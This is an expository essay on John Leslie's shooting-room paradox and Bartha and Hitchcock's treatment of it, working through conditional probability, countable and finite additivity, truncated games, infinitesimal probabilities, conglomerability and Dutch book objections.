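# Bartha and Hitchcock on John Leslie's shooting-room paradox

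## The shooting room and its two answers

In the shooting-room paradox, best known from the work of the philosopher John Leslie, people enter a room in ever larger groups, and each group dies if a roll of two dice comes up double six. Each person who enters seems to face a 1/36 chance of death, yet about 90% of all the people who enter will die. In *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999), the philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock ask which of the two numbers a rational person in the story should believe. They argue that standard probability theory supports only 1/36. If the theory is loosened so that infinitely many people can have equal chances of each place in the queue, they think both numbers are right, for people who know different things.

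Leslie used the case to defend the Doomsday argument, which holds that our early place in the order of human births makes early human extinction more probable than we thought. If the human population grows geometrically, as the groups in the room do, most people who ever live belong to the last generation. Leslie inferred that we probably belong to it too.

Bartha and Hitchcock credit Leslie with the original formulation of the paradox, as does the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders* (2015) quotes Aaronson's retelling, in which a madman kidnaps ten people, then a hundred, and kills if the dice show a pair of ones. Leslie discusses the case in his book *The End of the World* (1996), and his *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008) refers readers to the book for it.

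### The game

Bartha and Hitchcock tell the story through a man named George. He reads a rhyme above the door saying that he has a 1/36 chance of dying and that 90% of those who enter will die. Inside, an executioner announces that he will roll two ordinary dice, and that George and anyone else in the room will die if he rolls a double six.

The executioner calls one person into the room for the first round, nine for the second and ninety for the third, with each later group ten times the size of the one before. If a roll of two dice shows anything except a double six, the group goes free and he calls the next one. Nobody enters twice. At the first double six, he kills the group in the room and the game ends.

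| Round | People entering | Total so far | Share who die if the game ends here | Probability that it ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1/36 ≈ 2.78% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 35/36 × 1/36 ≈ 2.70% |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 90% | (35/36)² × 1/36 ≈ 2.63% |
| 4 | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | (35/36)³ × 1/36 ≈ 2.55% |

From the second round on, round n brings in 9 × 10^(n−2) people and raises the total to 10^(n−1), so the newest group is always nine tenths of everyone who has entered. The second group has nine people to make that share exact. Aaronson's groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 give 90.9% at the second round and 90.1% at the third, and the share keeps falling towards 90% without reaching it. The one exception in the original game is a double six on the first roll, which kills the only player. Bartha and Hitchcock say they left this out of the verse for the sake of the rhythm. The exception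 makes little difference, because the share who die, averaged over all the ways the game can end, is 35/36 × 90% + 1/36 × 100%, or about 90.3%.

All of this assumes that the game does end. The probability that it ends at some round or other is the sum of the last column, continued without limit:

1/36 + (35/36)(1/36) + (35/36)²(1/36) + … = (1/36) × 1/(1 − 35/36) = 1.

The chance that the game is still going after n rolls is (35/36)^n. This falls below one half at the 25th roll, to about 6% at the 100th, and below one in a million by the 500th. The game could continue forever without a double six, just as a coin tossed forever might never land heads, but the probability of this is zero.

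The story also needs an immortal executioner, a room with movable walls, and a countably infinite population, meaning one person for every whole number. The population is the serious requirement, because eleven rounds use up ten billion people, more than are alive today. The chance that the game reaches an eleventh round is about three in four, so on the real Earth the executioner would most likely run out of people before anyone died.

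### Why a 1/36 chance can go with 90% deaths

Bartha and Hitchcock regard the rhyme's apparent contradiction as an easy part of the puzzle. We can expect the frequency of an outcome in a group to match each member's chance of it only if two conditions hold, and neither holds in the shooting room.

One condition is that the individual outcomes are independent. If a thousand people each rolled their own dice, about 28 would die, and 900 deaths would be astonishing. In the fourth round, however, 900 people share a single roll, so they all die or all live, and 900 deaths are no more surprising than one double six.

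The other condition is that when the game stops does not depend on the results. Suppose the executioner had to play exactly four rounds whatever the dice did, and killed every group that drew a double six. Because everyone in a group shares one roll, the results would still vary widely between games. In about 89% of them nobody would die, and occasionally 900 people would die at once. But over many such games the deaths would average out to 1/36 of the players. In the actual game he stops only when a group dies, and that group is always the largest so far, so the share of players who have died is at its highest when the game ends.

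Bartha and Hitchcock point out that drug trials have the same problem. Doctors have an ethical duty to continue treatments that appear to help and to stop those that do not, so when a trial ends depends on its results so far.

A reader's comment on *The Shooting Room Paradox* (2006), a philosophy blog post, compares the shooting room to supermarkets that put up Christmas decorations only in December. If ten times as many people shop in December as in the rest of the year combined, about 91% of shoppers see decorations, although most months have none. Similarly, double sixes are rare among rounds, but the round that has one also has most of the players. The post concludes that each player's chance of dying is 1/36 even though 90% of players die, because it holds that chance has to do with causes and not with frequencies.

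That seems right about the dice. It does not yet tell anyone in the story what to believe.

### George and Tracy

The harder puzzle is what credence George should have that he will die. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, someone who is exactly as confident of rain as of heads on a fair coin has a credence of 1/2 in rain.

George understands the game, so he knows that he will die if and only if the coming roll is a double six, and that the chance of this is 1/36. To get from this chance to a credence, he needs what the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle, which says that if you know the chance of an event is p, your credence in it should be p, so long as you have no "inadmissible" information. Inadmissible information is evidence about the outcome beyond the chances themselves, such as a glimpse of the dice after they have landed. George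 has no such evidence, so his credence should be 1/36. This holds even if he is blindfolded and doesn't know which round he is in, as Bartha and Hitchcock allow, because the chance of a double six is the same in every round.

Now take George's mother, Tracy. She also understands the game, and she knows that the executioner called George. Then she hears on the news that the game has ended, with no word of who survived. Her reasoning goes like this:

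1. The game has ended, so only a finite number of people entered the room, and George was one of them.
2. Of those people, 90% died, or all of them if the game ended in the first round.
3. She knows nothing else that bears on whether George was in the final group.
4. If all you know about someone's fate is that they belonged to a certain group, your credence that they died should equal the share of the group that died.

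So her credence should be 0.9. Most of us would reason this way about a relative on a ship that sank, killing nine tenths of its passengers. Bartha and Hitchcock later attack the third premise, but nothing in the story so far gives a reason to doubt it.

A commenter on the blog post, who goes by Blar, has a good argument that Tracy has not simply confused a frequency with a chance. Blar changes the game one step at a time. First, the executioner rolls before each group comes in and tells them the result once they are inside. Next, he makes all his rolls, up to the first double six, before anyone enters. Then he calls all the groups at once, into separate rooms. Last, he puts each person in a private cubicle, so that nobody knows which group they are in. He is now about to shoot 90% of the people, and none of them can tell which 90%. An answer of 1/36 looks absurd here, so Blar asks anyone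 who thinks it was right for the original game to say at which step it stopped being right.

The blogger picked the step at which all the dice are rolled before anyone enters. From that step on, anyone in a room can be sure that a double six has come up for some group, and so knows what Tracy knows.

### News that should change nothing

Bartha and Hitchcock first say that George and Tracy have exactly the same information, then admit that this is a white lie, because Tracy knows that the game is over and George does not. The particular evidence Tracy has makes it hard to resolve the paradox by appealing to this difference, even though people with different evidence can rationally have different credences.

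Suppose George phones his mother from the room just before the roll. She now knows everything he knows, so her credence that he will die should be 1/36, like his. Later she hears that the game has ended, and her credence rises to 0.9, more than thirty times as high, even though she had already assigned probability 1 to the game ending.

Some notation shows how bad this is. Let G be the event that George is called at some round, F the event that the game finishes with a double six, and D the event that George dies. P(A|B) stands for the conditional probability of A given B, which is the credence in A that a person should have on learning B and nothing more. Hájek (2003) traces the orthodox formula for it to Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933:

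P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

For example, the probability of a double six given that the first die shows a six is 1/36 divided by 1/6, which is 1/6. George has learned G, so his credence should be P(D|G). Tracy has learned both G and F, so hers should be P(D|G and F). Since P(F) = 1, the games that never finish have probability zero, and leaving them out changes no probability. So P(D and G and F) is the same as P(D and G), and P(G and F) is the same as P(G). Therefore

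P(D|G and F) = P(D and G and F) / P(G and F) = P(D and G) / P(G) = P(D|G).

The two credences have to be equal, and the two arguments put them at 0.9 and 1/36.

One could fairly reply that Tracy's news is inadmissible in Lewis's sense, because it is about how the dice fell, so the Principal Principle does not oblige her to stay at 1/36. But this does not explain how she could learn anything from hearing something to which she already gave probability 1.

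A commenter on the blog post gave another reply, that since the game might go on for ever, the 90% figure holds only on the condition that a shooting takes place, and so does not conflict with 1/36. The blogger at first agreed that this dissolved the paradox, but later had doubts, because the probability that no shooting takes place appears to be zero, and a condition that is certain to be met should make no difference.

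*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* presents the problem through the credences of a single player who bets on the outcome. When she places the bet, her credence that she will lose is 1/36. She also knows, with probability 1, that the game will end and that at the debriefing her credence that she lost will be at least 9/10. This violates Reflection, the principle that your present credence should equal the credence you expect to have after learning more. If you are sure that better information will leave you 90% confident of something, it is hard to see what could justify being less than 3% confident of it now. Bartha and Hitchcock do not accept any solution that approves of such a player, a strong demand that rules out simply declaring both answers correct.

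So either one of the two arguments is unsound, or learning something with probability 1 can change a rational credence. Leslie thought the right answer depended on whether the dice were deterministic. Bartha and Hitchcock instead ask whether the formula for conditional probability applies. The proof that the two credences are equal divides by P(G), the prior probability that George would ever be called, which is valid only if P(G) is greater than zero. That depends on how the executioner chooses his victims from an infinite population, which the rules of the game do not specify.

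## What ordinary probability theory says

Bartha and Hitchcock fill this gap with draft numbers. Before the game starts, every member of the infinite population gets a different whole number, which only the executioner knows. He calls people in the order of their numbers, so number 1 enters in round one, numbers 2 to 10 in round two, and numbers 11 to 100 in round three. Whether he ever calls George depends on George's number and on how long the dice keep the game going.

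George and Tracy start with the same prior, that is, the same credences about his draft number before they learn that he was called. If their priors differed, it would be unsurprising for them to end up with different credences about his death. They also treat the draft numbers as independent of the dice, so learning George's number would not change their credences about how long the game will last. This assumption is reasonable if the executioner rolls fair dice and cannot foresee the results, but it fails in some versions of the story.

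### Why some places must be likelier than others

Standard probability theory includes a rule called countable additivity. If we can number mutually exclusive events 1, 2, 3 and so on, even without end, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. For example, a fair coin has probability 1/2 of first landing heads on the first toss, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on, so the probability that it ever lands heads is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

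George certainly holds some draft number, so the probabilities of all the draft numbers must add up to 1. Suppose each had the same probability k. If k is zero, the sum is 0. If k is greater than zero, however small, the sum is infinite. No value of k gives 1, so a prior that obeys the rule cannot give every draft number the same probability.

The probabilities must instead shrink towards zero as the numbers grow. Every prior is therefore biased towards early places. For some finite N, George must be 99% sure of being among the first N people, although infinitely many places come later. The bias can be slight. In *The Snake Eyes Paradox*, Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023) analyse a version in which the groups double in size. They suggest a prior on which a player has a one-in-a-million chance of being first in the queue, and each later place is 99.9999% as likely as the one before it. Neighbouring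 places are almost equally likely, but the player is still 99% sure of being among the first 4.6 million.

### Every such prior gives 1/36

Let q_n be the prior probability that George belongs to group n. He enters the room in round n if he belongs to that group and the first n − 1 rolls all miss double six, which has probability q_n × (35/36)^(n−1). To die there, he also needs the next roll to be a double six, which multiplies the probability by 1/36. Adding up over all the rounds gives

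P(G) = q_1 + q_2(35/36) + q_3(35/36)² + …

P(D and G) = q_1(1/36) + q_2(35/36)(1/36) + q_3(35/36)²(1/36) + … = P(G)/36.

The q's add up to 1, so at least one of them is greater than zero, and therefore so is P(G). We can then divide by P(G) to get P(D|G) = 1/36, whatever the q's are. Since P(F) = 1, learning that the game has ended doesn't change this probability, so P(D|G and F) = 1/36 as well.

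As an example, let q_n = 1/2^n, so that George has a 1/2 chance of being in group one, a 1/4 chance of being in group two, and so on. Then P(G) is a geometric series that begins with 1/2 and shrinks by a factor of 35/72 at each step:

P(G) = (1/2) / (1 − 35/72) = 36/37, and P(D and G) = 36/37 × 1/36 = 1/37.

Dividing 1/37 by 36/37 gives 1/36.

The argument for 0.9 wrongly assumes that Tracy knows nothing else that bears on whether George was in the final group, when in fact her prior does. Suppose, in the example, that the game ended in round four. Of the 1,000 people who entered, 900 died, but Tracy thought it much more likely that George was number 1 than that he was anywhere in the fourth group. Given that he entered, her credence that he was in the last group should be q_4/(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4) = (1/16)/(15/16) = 1/15.

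In a note, Bartha and Hitchcock allow one exception. If Tracy sees a full list of the players, she learns how long the game lasted, and for some lengths her credence that George died can rationally be 0.9. Take a prior that spreads all its probability evenly over the first million draft numbers, which make up the first seven groups. If she learns that the game ended in any round from the second to the seventh, her credence should be exactly 0.9. If it ended later, her credence should be zero, because George had already left the room. Given that he was called, the chance that the game ended within seven rounds is only about 3%, so her credence averaged over the possible lengths is still about 0.9 × 3%, or 1/36. With other priors, her credence falls less abruptly as the length increases, but it must still fall eventually, because 0.9 can be right for only finitely many lengths.

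This also removes the conflict with Reflection described earlier. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* includes a calculation for a player who counts the people at the debriefing and so learns how long the game was. Her credence that she lost may turn out high or low, but its expected value over the possible lengths is 1/36, the same as her credence when she bets.

### The Dice Room

The data analyst Kevin Van Horn reached the same answer in 2015, apparently without knowing the earlier proof. In *Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders*, he takes Aaronson's version with the madman and names the two lines of reasoning "proximate risk" and "proportion murdered". He calculates the victim's chance of death for proximate risk by summing over the groups the victim might be in, and for proportion murdered by summing over the steps at which the madman might kill. Both sums come to 1/36. Proportion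 murdered seemed to give 0.9 only because the informal argument makes each group ten times as probable as the one before it. That can hold for some of the groups but not all of them, since the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, defended the second argument against a student who complained that it conditions on a future event, the point at which the game ends. Aaronson replied that the answer is about the same for every end point, so the condition can be dropped. Under countable additivity, the principle behind this reply is sound: if you are sure that one item on a list is true, and would be 90% confident of something whichever item it was, you should be 90% confident of it now. But no countably additive prior gives 90% for every end point. When the student suggested that the infinite population might be the source of the problem, Aaronson conceded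 that an unlimited number of rolls might complicate matters, but said that there were variants without infinity.

### The trouble with an early bias

Although 1/36 follows from every permitted prior, Bartha and Hitchcock find the priors' bias towards early places "disquieting". George and Tracy have no idea how the executioner assigned the numbers, so they seem to have no reason to think number 7 likelier than number 7 trillion. Bartha and Hitchcock ask why the executioner should not be able to choose his victims in a random order, and they say the weakness of their own first solution is that it does not allow for this.

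One could reply that the bias does no harm, since we can make it as slight as we like without changing the answer. Reeves and Ivanhoe think this resolves the paradox. Van Horn made a related point in reply to a commenter on his forum post *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory*. The commenter objected that statisticians often represent ignorance by a flat prior whose total is infinite, so a prior's failure to add up to 1 cannot by itself refute the argument for 0.9. Van Horn answered that such a prior is legitimate only if its result is the limit of the results from flatter and flatter proper priors. In the shooting room, all of those results are 1/36.

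In *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, the mathematician Randall McCutcheon raises an objection that flattening the prior does not answer. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own credences but together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it will not should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it does not. The pair costs $1.20 and returns $1 whatever the weather. As Christensen (1996) explains, philosophers use such cases to argue that rational credences must obey the laws of probability.

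McCutcheon assumes that all potential players share one prior, because they all have the same evidence. Suppose it is the prior from the worked example, which gives each of them a credence of 1/4 in being in group two. A bookmaker sells each of 100 potential players a 25-cent ticket that pays $1 if its holder is in group two. Each buyer thinks the price is fair, and the bookmaker collects $25. But group two has only nine places, so he pays out at most $9, and the buyers together lose at least $16.

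The same trick works against any countably additive prior. Such a prior must give some group n a probability q_n greater than zero. The bookmaker sells tickets on that group for q_n dollars each to K people, where K is as large as he likes. He collects K × q_n dollars and pays out at most one dollar for each place in the group. The number of places is fixed, so with enough customers he is sure to profit. A flatter prior makes q_n smaller, so he needs more customers, but an infinite population always has enough.

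No single buyer is sure to lose, since any of the 100 might be one of the nine, so this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense. McCutcheon sees no reason to treat a group Dutch book as less damning than an ordinary one when the members regard one another as peers, as people with the same evidence and credences should. It is less clear that a group Dutch book shows that any one of them is irrational. The bet does show that the shared prior cannot describe any actual draft. If each of the 100 people had a 1/4 chance of being in group two, we should expect 25 of them there, but it holds nine. McCutcheon never published the paper, and the abstract of its last version, from 2019, mentions only "other vulnerabilities" where earlier abstracts had mentioned Dutch books.

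Giving up countable additivity does not prevent Dutch books either. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, traces Dutch book arguments for finite additivity, the weaker rule that covers only finite lists, to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and those for countable additivity to Ernest Adams and Jon Williamson. If George thinks all the draft numbers are equally likely and so gives each a probability of zero, he should be willing to give away a ticket that pays $1 if he is number 1, another that pays $1 if he is number 2, and so on without end. He must hold one of the numbers, so he is certain to lose $1. This book requires infinitely many bets, while McCutcheon's requires only finitely many but involves many people.

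### A game with a last round

Equal chances cause no difficulty in a finite population. Bartha and Hitchcock therefore turn to a truncated game, an idea they credit to Richard Johns. The executioner plays as before but stops after a fixed number of rounds, M, even if no double six has come up. In that case he frees the last group too, and the game is "safe". The population need only be large enough to fill M rounds, and George is equally likely to have any of its draft numbers.

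The smallest useful case has two rounds and ten people. Two rolls of two dice have 1,296 equally likely results, if we count a second roll even when the first ends the game. George has ten possible draft numbers, which makes 12,960 equally likely cases in total.

| What happens | All cases | Cases in which George enters | Cases in which he dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double six in round 1 | 360 | 36 | 36 |
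| Double six in round 2 | 350 | 350 | 315 |
| No double six (safe game) | 12,250 | 12,250 | 0 |
| Total | 12,960 | 12,636 | 351 |

George enters in 12,636 cases and dies in 351 of them, so P(D|G) = 351/12,636, which is exactly 1/36. The game finishes with a double six in 386 of the cases in which he enters, so P(F|G) = 386/12,636, or about 0.031. If Tracy learns that the game finished this way, only those 386 cases remain, and George dies in 351 of them. Her credence that he dies should therefore be 351/386, or about 0.91. George and Tracy are both right in this game. Their credences differ because a double six is far from certain, so learning that one came up gives Tracy evidence that George lacks.

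A safe ending was likely from the start in a two-round game, so the result is more striking with 100 rounds. The prior probability of a safe game is then only (35/36)^100, or about 6%, but it rises to about 97% once we know that the executioner called George.

This is because most of the possible players belong to the last permitted round. Suppose the population is just large enough to fill all 100 rounds. If the game ends in round 50, only one person in 10^50 has entered, so George almost certainly hasn't. If the game is safe, everyone has entered. Safe games therefore contribute 5.98 percentage points to George's chance of entering, and all other games together contribute about 0.19, so if he did enter, the game was very probably safe.

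This does not make the dice unfair. About 90% of the time, George's round is the last one, and a safe game then requires only that one roll miss double six, which has a 35/36 chance. Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023), in *Snake Eyes Cross Examination*, likewise warn that a player in the room should not expect a run of lucky rolls. Each roll from then on has the usual 1/36 chance of ending the game.

As M grows, the probability of a safe game given G settles at a limit, which we can find by comparing the ways in which George could have entered. If the game reaches its last round, a safe ending is 35 times as probable as a double six. An ending one round earlier is 36/35 times as probable as an ending in the last round, but by then only a tenth of the population has entered, so it counts for 36/350 as much. Each step further back multiplies this by another 36/350. The odds of a safe game against a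 finished one are therefore

35 : 1 + 36/350 + (36/350)² + … = 35 : 350/314 = 157 : 5.

So P(safe|G) tends to 157/162 and P(F|G) tends to 5/162, or about 3.1%. George can die only if the game finishes with a double six, so P(D|G) = P(F|G) × P(D|G and F). If both answers to the paradox, 1/36 and 9/10, are correct, P(F|G) must be (1/36)/(9/10) = 5/162, which matches the limit above. Van Horn found the same value for a large finite population in the Dice Room, writing it as 10/9 × 1/36. In the doubling version, about half the players die, so Reeves and Ivanhoe calculate the corresponding figure as (1/36)/(1/2) = 1/18.

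All these results depend on what the executioner does when he runs out of rounds, as a commenter on Van Horn's post pointed out. If he killed the last group regardless of the dice, George's risk in the two-round game would be about 90%. Reeves and Ivanhoe, arguing one side of a dispute on the prediction-market site Manifold, defend the rule that frees the last group. Survivors in the original game live because their roll was not a double six, and the same is true of the last group in a safe game. To kill them, the executioner would need a new rule that ignores the dice. That seems right, and it also answers Aaronson's suggestion that the puzzle has variants without infinity. In a finite Dice Room, about 90% of the players die whenever the game ends, unless it ends because the madman runs out of people, and a player is most likely to be in a game that ends that way.

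We can approach the original game, with equal chances for everyone, in two ways that give Tracy different credences. If we keep the population infinite and flatten the prior, her credence stays at 1/36 however flat the prior becomes. If we keep the chances equal and enlarge a finite population, her credence tends to 0.9. The difference comes from games that run past all the places George was at all likely to hold. With an infinite population, the executioner continues until he kills a group of strangers, and Tracy hears that the game has ended. In the truncated game, with its finite population, he stops and lets everyone go, so when Tracy hears of a double six, she can rule those games out.

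## Equal chances for infinitely many people

A de Finetti lottery, named after Bruno de Finetti, has one ticket for every whole number, and each ticket is equally likely to win. Countable additivity rules out such a lottery, so de Finetti rejected countable additivity. In *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, Bartha (2004) quotes him as finding it strange that a formal axiom should force people to put almost all their confidence in some finite set of tickets. Bartha and Hitchcock think Tracy's 0.9 rests on the same intuition, with George's draft number as the winning ticket.

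De Finetti kept only finite additivity, the rule for finite lists. Each ticket and every finite set of tickets then has probability 0. The full set has probability 1, and the even-numbered tickets can have probability 1/2. This breaks no rule because finite additivity does not apply to infinite sums.

But if George is equally likely to have any draft number, his chance of being called is zero however long the game lasts, because a game of n rounds uses only 10^(n−1) people out of an infinite population. The event G therefore has probability zero or, in some versions of the mathematics, no probability at all. Bartha and Hitchcock call such events "measurably challenged". P(D and G)/P(G) is then undefined, so the earlier proof that George and Tracy must agree fails.

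### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

Bartha and Hitchcock illustrate their remedy with a dartboard one metre square. The dart is equally likely to hit any point, so its chance of landing in a region equals the region's area. If it lands on the horizontal line across the middle, the probability that it is in the left half is surely 1/2. But a line has no area, so dividing the area of its left half by the area of the whole line gives 0/0. They therefore thicken the line into a strip extending ε above and below it. The strip has area 2ε and its left half has area ε, which gives ε/2ε = 1/2. The answer is the same however thin the strip is, so they take 1/2 as the probability for the line itself.

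In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) collects many cases of this kind and argues that conditional probability is not just a ratio. For example, you can be 50% confident that a coin will land heads given that Joe tosses it fairly, even if you have no credence about whether Joe will toss it. If Hájek is right, it makes sense to ask for P(D|G) even though the ratio is undefined.

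Conditioning on an event of probability zero can also overturn a certainty. Before the throw, the probability that the dart will miss the line is 1, but if you learn that it hit the line, you should lower this to zero. Conditioning on an event of positive probability can never lower a probability of 1. Bartha and Hitchcock see the difference as an advantage, because critics call probabilistic theories of belief dogmatic on the grounds that a person who once gives something probability 1 can never doubt it again.

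### From a finite game to an infinite one

For the shooting room, Bartha and Hitchcock need a substitute for the strip, and they find one in nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. A hyperfinite number, as they use the term, is larger than every ordinary whole number but obeys the same arithmetic. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Roughly, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents a hyperfinite number, because it eventually passes any ordinary number, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal. Multiplying them term by term gives 1, 1, 1, …, which represents the ordinary number 1.

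They start from the truncated game with M rounds. Their formula for the probability of a safe game simplifies to

P(safe|G) = 157/(162 − 5x), where x = (36/350)^M.

Bartha and Hitchcock then let M be hyperfinite. This makes x infinitesimal, and P(safe|G) differs from 157/162 only by an infinitesimal, which they drop. The population is also hyperfinite, so every draft number can have the same infinitesimal probability.

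This game still differs from the original, because George could have an infinite draft number and the first double six could come in an infinite round. Bartha and Hitchcock therefore count George as called, and the game as finished, only if this happens after finitely many rounds. With that restriction, neither G nor F has a defined probability, so they approximate both by the matching events in games with a hyperfinite cut-off, just as the strip approximates the line. Every sufficiently small hyperfinite cut-off gives the same real number, which they take as the probability given G.

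Last, they return to a population with one person for every ordinary whole number, matching each event in this game with an event in the previous one. One kind of outcome has no match. With a hyperfinite population, a game could go on forever without reaching George, but with a countable population it would reach everyone. Given that the executioner does call George, this outcome has probability zero, so they can ignore it. The results are

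P(D|G) = 1/36, P(D|G and F) = 9/10, and P(F|G) = 5/162.

So George and Tracy are both right. A game that ends calls only finitely many people out of an infinite population, while a game that never ends calls everyone. The probability of a never-ending game is initially zero, but learning that the executioner called George raises it to about 97%. Tracy's news rules out a never-ending game, which raises her credence that George died from 1/36 to 0.9, a factor of 162/5.

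Bartha and Hitchcock compare their infinitesimals to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians use to prove theorems about real numbers. They do not claim that anyone has infinitesimal degrees of belief. The final probabilities are all real but only finitely additive. Given G, the probability that the game lasts exactly n rounds is zero for every n, yet the probability that it lasts some finite number of rounds is 5/162.

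Others take infinitesimal probabilities at face value. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, treat them as the final answer to problems about infinite lotteries. Hájek objects that nobody can specify which infinitesimal they mean, because the usual constructions depend on choices that nobody can fully describe. Harris (2026), in *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers*, avoids this for simple events. The surreal numbers include a particular infinite number, ω, so each ticket can have probability 1/ω, and the odd tickets from 3 upwards have probability 1/2 − 1/ω. This does not settle the shooting room, however. In a game of n rounds, George's chance of being called would be 10^(n−1)/ω. Averaging over the possible lengths would mean adding up

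(1/36ω) × (1 + 350/36 + (350/36)² + …),

and the sum in brackets grows without limit.

### How much depends on the cut-off

Hájek also warns that a badly chosen strip gives a wrong answer. If the strip on the dartboard were twice as wide on the left as on the right, the method would give 2/3 instead of 1/2, no matter how thin the strip became.

The shooting room involves a similar choice. Suppose that in the truncated game the executioner stops calling people after M rounds, but then keeps rolling in an empty room until he gets a double six or has rolled 25 more times. George's risk is still 1/36. For large M, a double six comes up in about 52% of the cases in which the executioner calls George, so when Tracy hears that one came up, her credence should be only about 5%. If the executioner keeps rolling until he gets a double six, with no limit on the extra rolls, her credence should be 1/36.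 In all of these games everyone has an equal chance of each draft number, and the first M rounds are the same as in the original.

Bartha and Hitchcock could reply that only their version keeps the rule that a double six after the first round kills nine tenths of the players. That is a good reason to prefer their version, but the rule is a further assumption, because equal chances alone do not determine Tracy's credence. Bottazzi and Katz (2025) similarly show, in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, that the conditions people commonly impose on an ideal fair spinner do not determine a unique mathematical model, with or without infinitesimals.

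### The next roll

In *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, McCutcheon asks how likely George is to be in the last group that goes free, the one just before the fatal round. If the game finishes after many rounds, 90% of the players are in the fatal group and 9% are in the group before it. On Bartha and Hitchcock's figures, the answer is therefore

5/162 × 9/100 = 1/360.

But George knows that he will be in that group if his own roll misses double six and the next one does not. With fair dice, this has a chance of 35/36 × 1/36 = 35/1296, which is nearly ten times as high. Bartha and Hitchcock use the Principal Principle to get George's 1/36 for a single roll, so they need to explain why it does not apply to two. Their figures imply that if George walks out alive, his credence in a double six on the next roll should be 1/350.

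When the executioner calls George in the truncated game, George is in the last permitted round about 90% of the time, and then there is no next roll. The chance that he is in an earlier round is 36/350, which gives 36/350 × 35/36 × 1/36 = 1/360. This figure makes sense in a game that can run out of rounds, but it is not justified in the original game, where the executioner always rolls again after a miss.

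### Certain in every case, doubtful overall

George's credence that the game will end has a similar problem, although Bartha and Hitchcock do not draw this consequence from their numbers. Suppose George learns that he is in round seven. The game will then end unless double six never comes up, which has probability zero, so he should be certain that it will end. The same is true of every other round. Yet while he knows only that he is in some round, his credence that the game will end is supposed to be 5/162, or about 3%.

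This is a failure of conglomerability. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains, conglomerability requires an event's probability to lie within the range of values it could take once you learn which of a list of exclusive possibilities is true. Here all those values are 1, so 5/162 is outside the range. Countably additive probabilities always satisfy this requirement on a countable list. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, cites a proof that, under quite general conditions, merely finitely additive probabilities always violate it on some countable list.

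Tracy has the same problem. After she hears that the game has ended, her credence that George died is 0.9. If she then learned which round he was in, her credence would have to drop to 1/36, whichever round it was. If she learned the length of the game instead, it would stay at 0.9. George concludes that his probability of dying is 1/36 because it would be 1/36 whatever his round, while Tracy concludes that it is 0.9 because it would be 0.9 whatever the length of the game. Once the game has ended, Bartha and Hitchcock accept Tracy's inference and reject George's, although the dice are just as fair as before.

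These failures can cost money. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) gives the general result that a failure of conglomerability allows a Dutch book made of countably many bets. George should be willing to sell, for about 3 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the game ends. When he learns his round, he should be willing to buy it back for $1, so he loses about 97 cents whichever round he is in.

He also violates Reflection, because he can foresee that learning his round will make him certain that the game will end. Bartha and Hitchcock avoid the original conflict with Reflection over George's death, because his expected credence after hearing whether the game has ended is 5/162 × 0.9 = 1/36, as it should be. But they do so only by making him doubt that the game will end, which McCutcheon finds no more satisfactory. Reflection is itself controversial. Zollman and Dorst (2025) take up a continuing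 dispute over whether Dutch book arguments support it in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*.

### The Brutal Room

McCutcheon traces the paradox to the number of players. If p is the chance that the game continues after each round, the expected number of players is

1 + 9p × (1 + 10p + (10p)² + …).

The expected number of players is finite only if p, the probability that the game continues after each round, is below 1/10. In the shooting room p is 35/36, so the expected number is infinite, even though every game that ends has finitely many players.

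For comparison, McCutcheon describes a "Brutal Room", in which players bet instead of facing execution. They win on a double six and lose on anything else, and the game continues only while they win. Here p is 1/36, and the expected number of players is 35/26, or about 1.35. McCutcheon imagines that such games have always been played and always will be, and that everyone plays in exactly one. Since everyone is then certain to play, nobody needs a prior that spreads their chances evenly over an infinite queue.

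A player in the Brutal Room should be about 74% confident that she is in round one, 19% in round two and 5% in round three, and the probabilities for all the rounds add up to 1. When all the players meet after the game, she will be alone with probability 13/18, in which case she will know that she lost. Otherwise her credence that she won will be 1/10. Her expected credence that she won is therefore 5/18 × 1/10 = 1/36, which is also the chance of a double six, so the two lines of reasoning agree.

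The same method fails in the shooting room. George would have to think round two 8.75 times as likely as round one, and each later round about 9.7 times as likely as the one before. No set of probabilities in those proportions adds up to 1. McCutcheon therefore groups the shooting room with puzzles such as the St Petersburg paradox, which involves a gamble with an infinite expected payoff, and doubts that it has a straightforward solution. This diagnosis seems right when everyone has an equal chance of being called. In a finite population, George's chance is the expected number of players divided by the population, and this calculation breaks down when the expected number is infinite.

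### Can the fair lottery survive?

Bartha's 2004 paper defends equal chances without assigning each ticket in the lottery a probability of zero, as de Finetti did. A price of zero for a ticket is too low, because the ticket might win, and any positive price is too high. Bartha concludes that a single ticket may have no fair price, although two tickets can still be equally good. For example, George might agree to receive $1 if his draft number is 7 and pay $1 if it is 7 trillion. If he thinks this trade is fair, he treats the two numbers as equally likely without pricing a bet on either one alone. The usual Dutch book against the lottery cannot be constructed, because it needs a price for every ticket.

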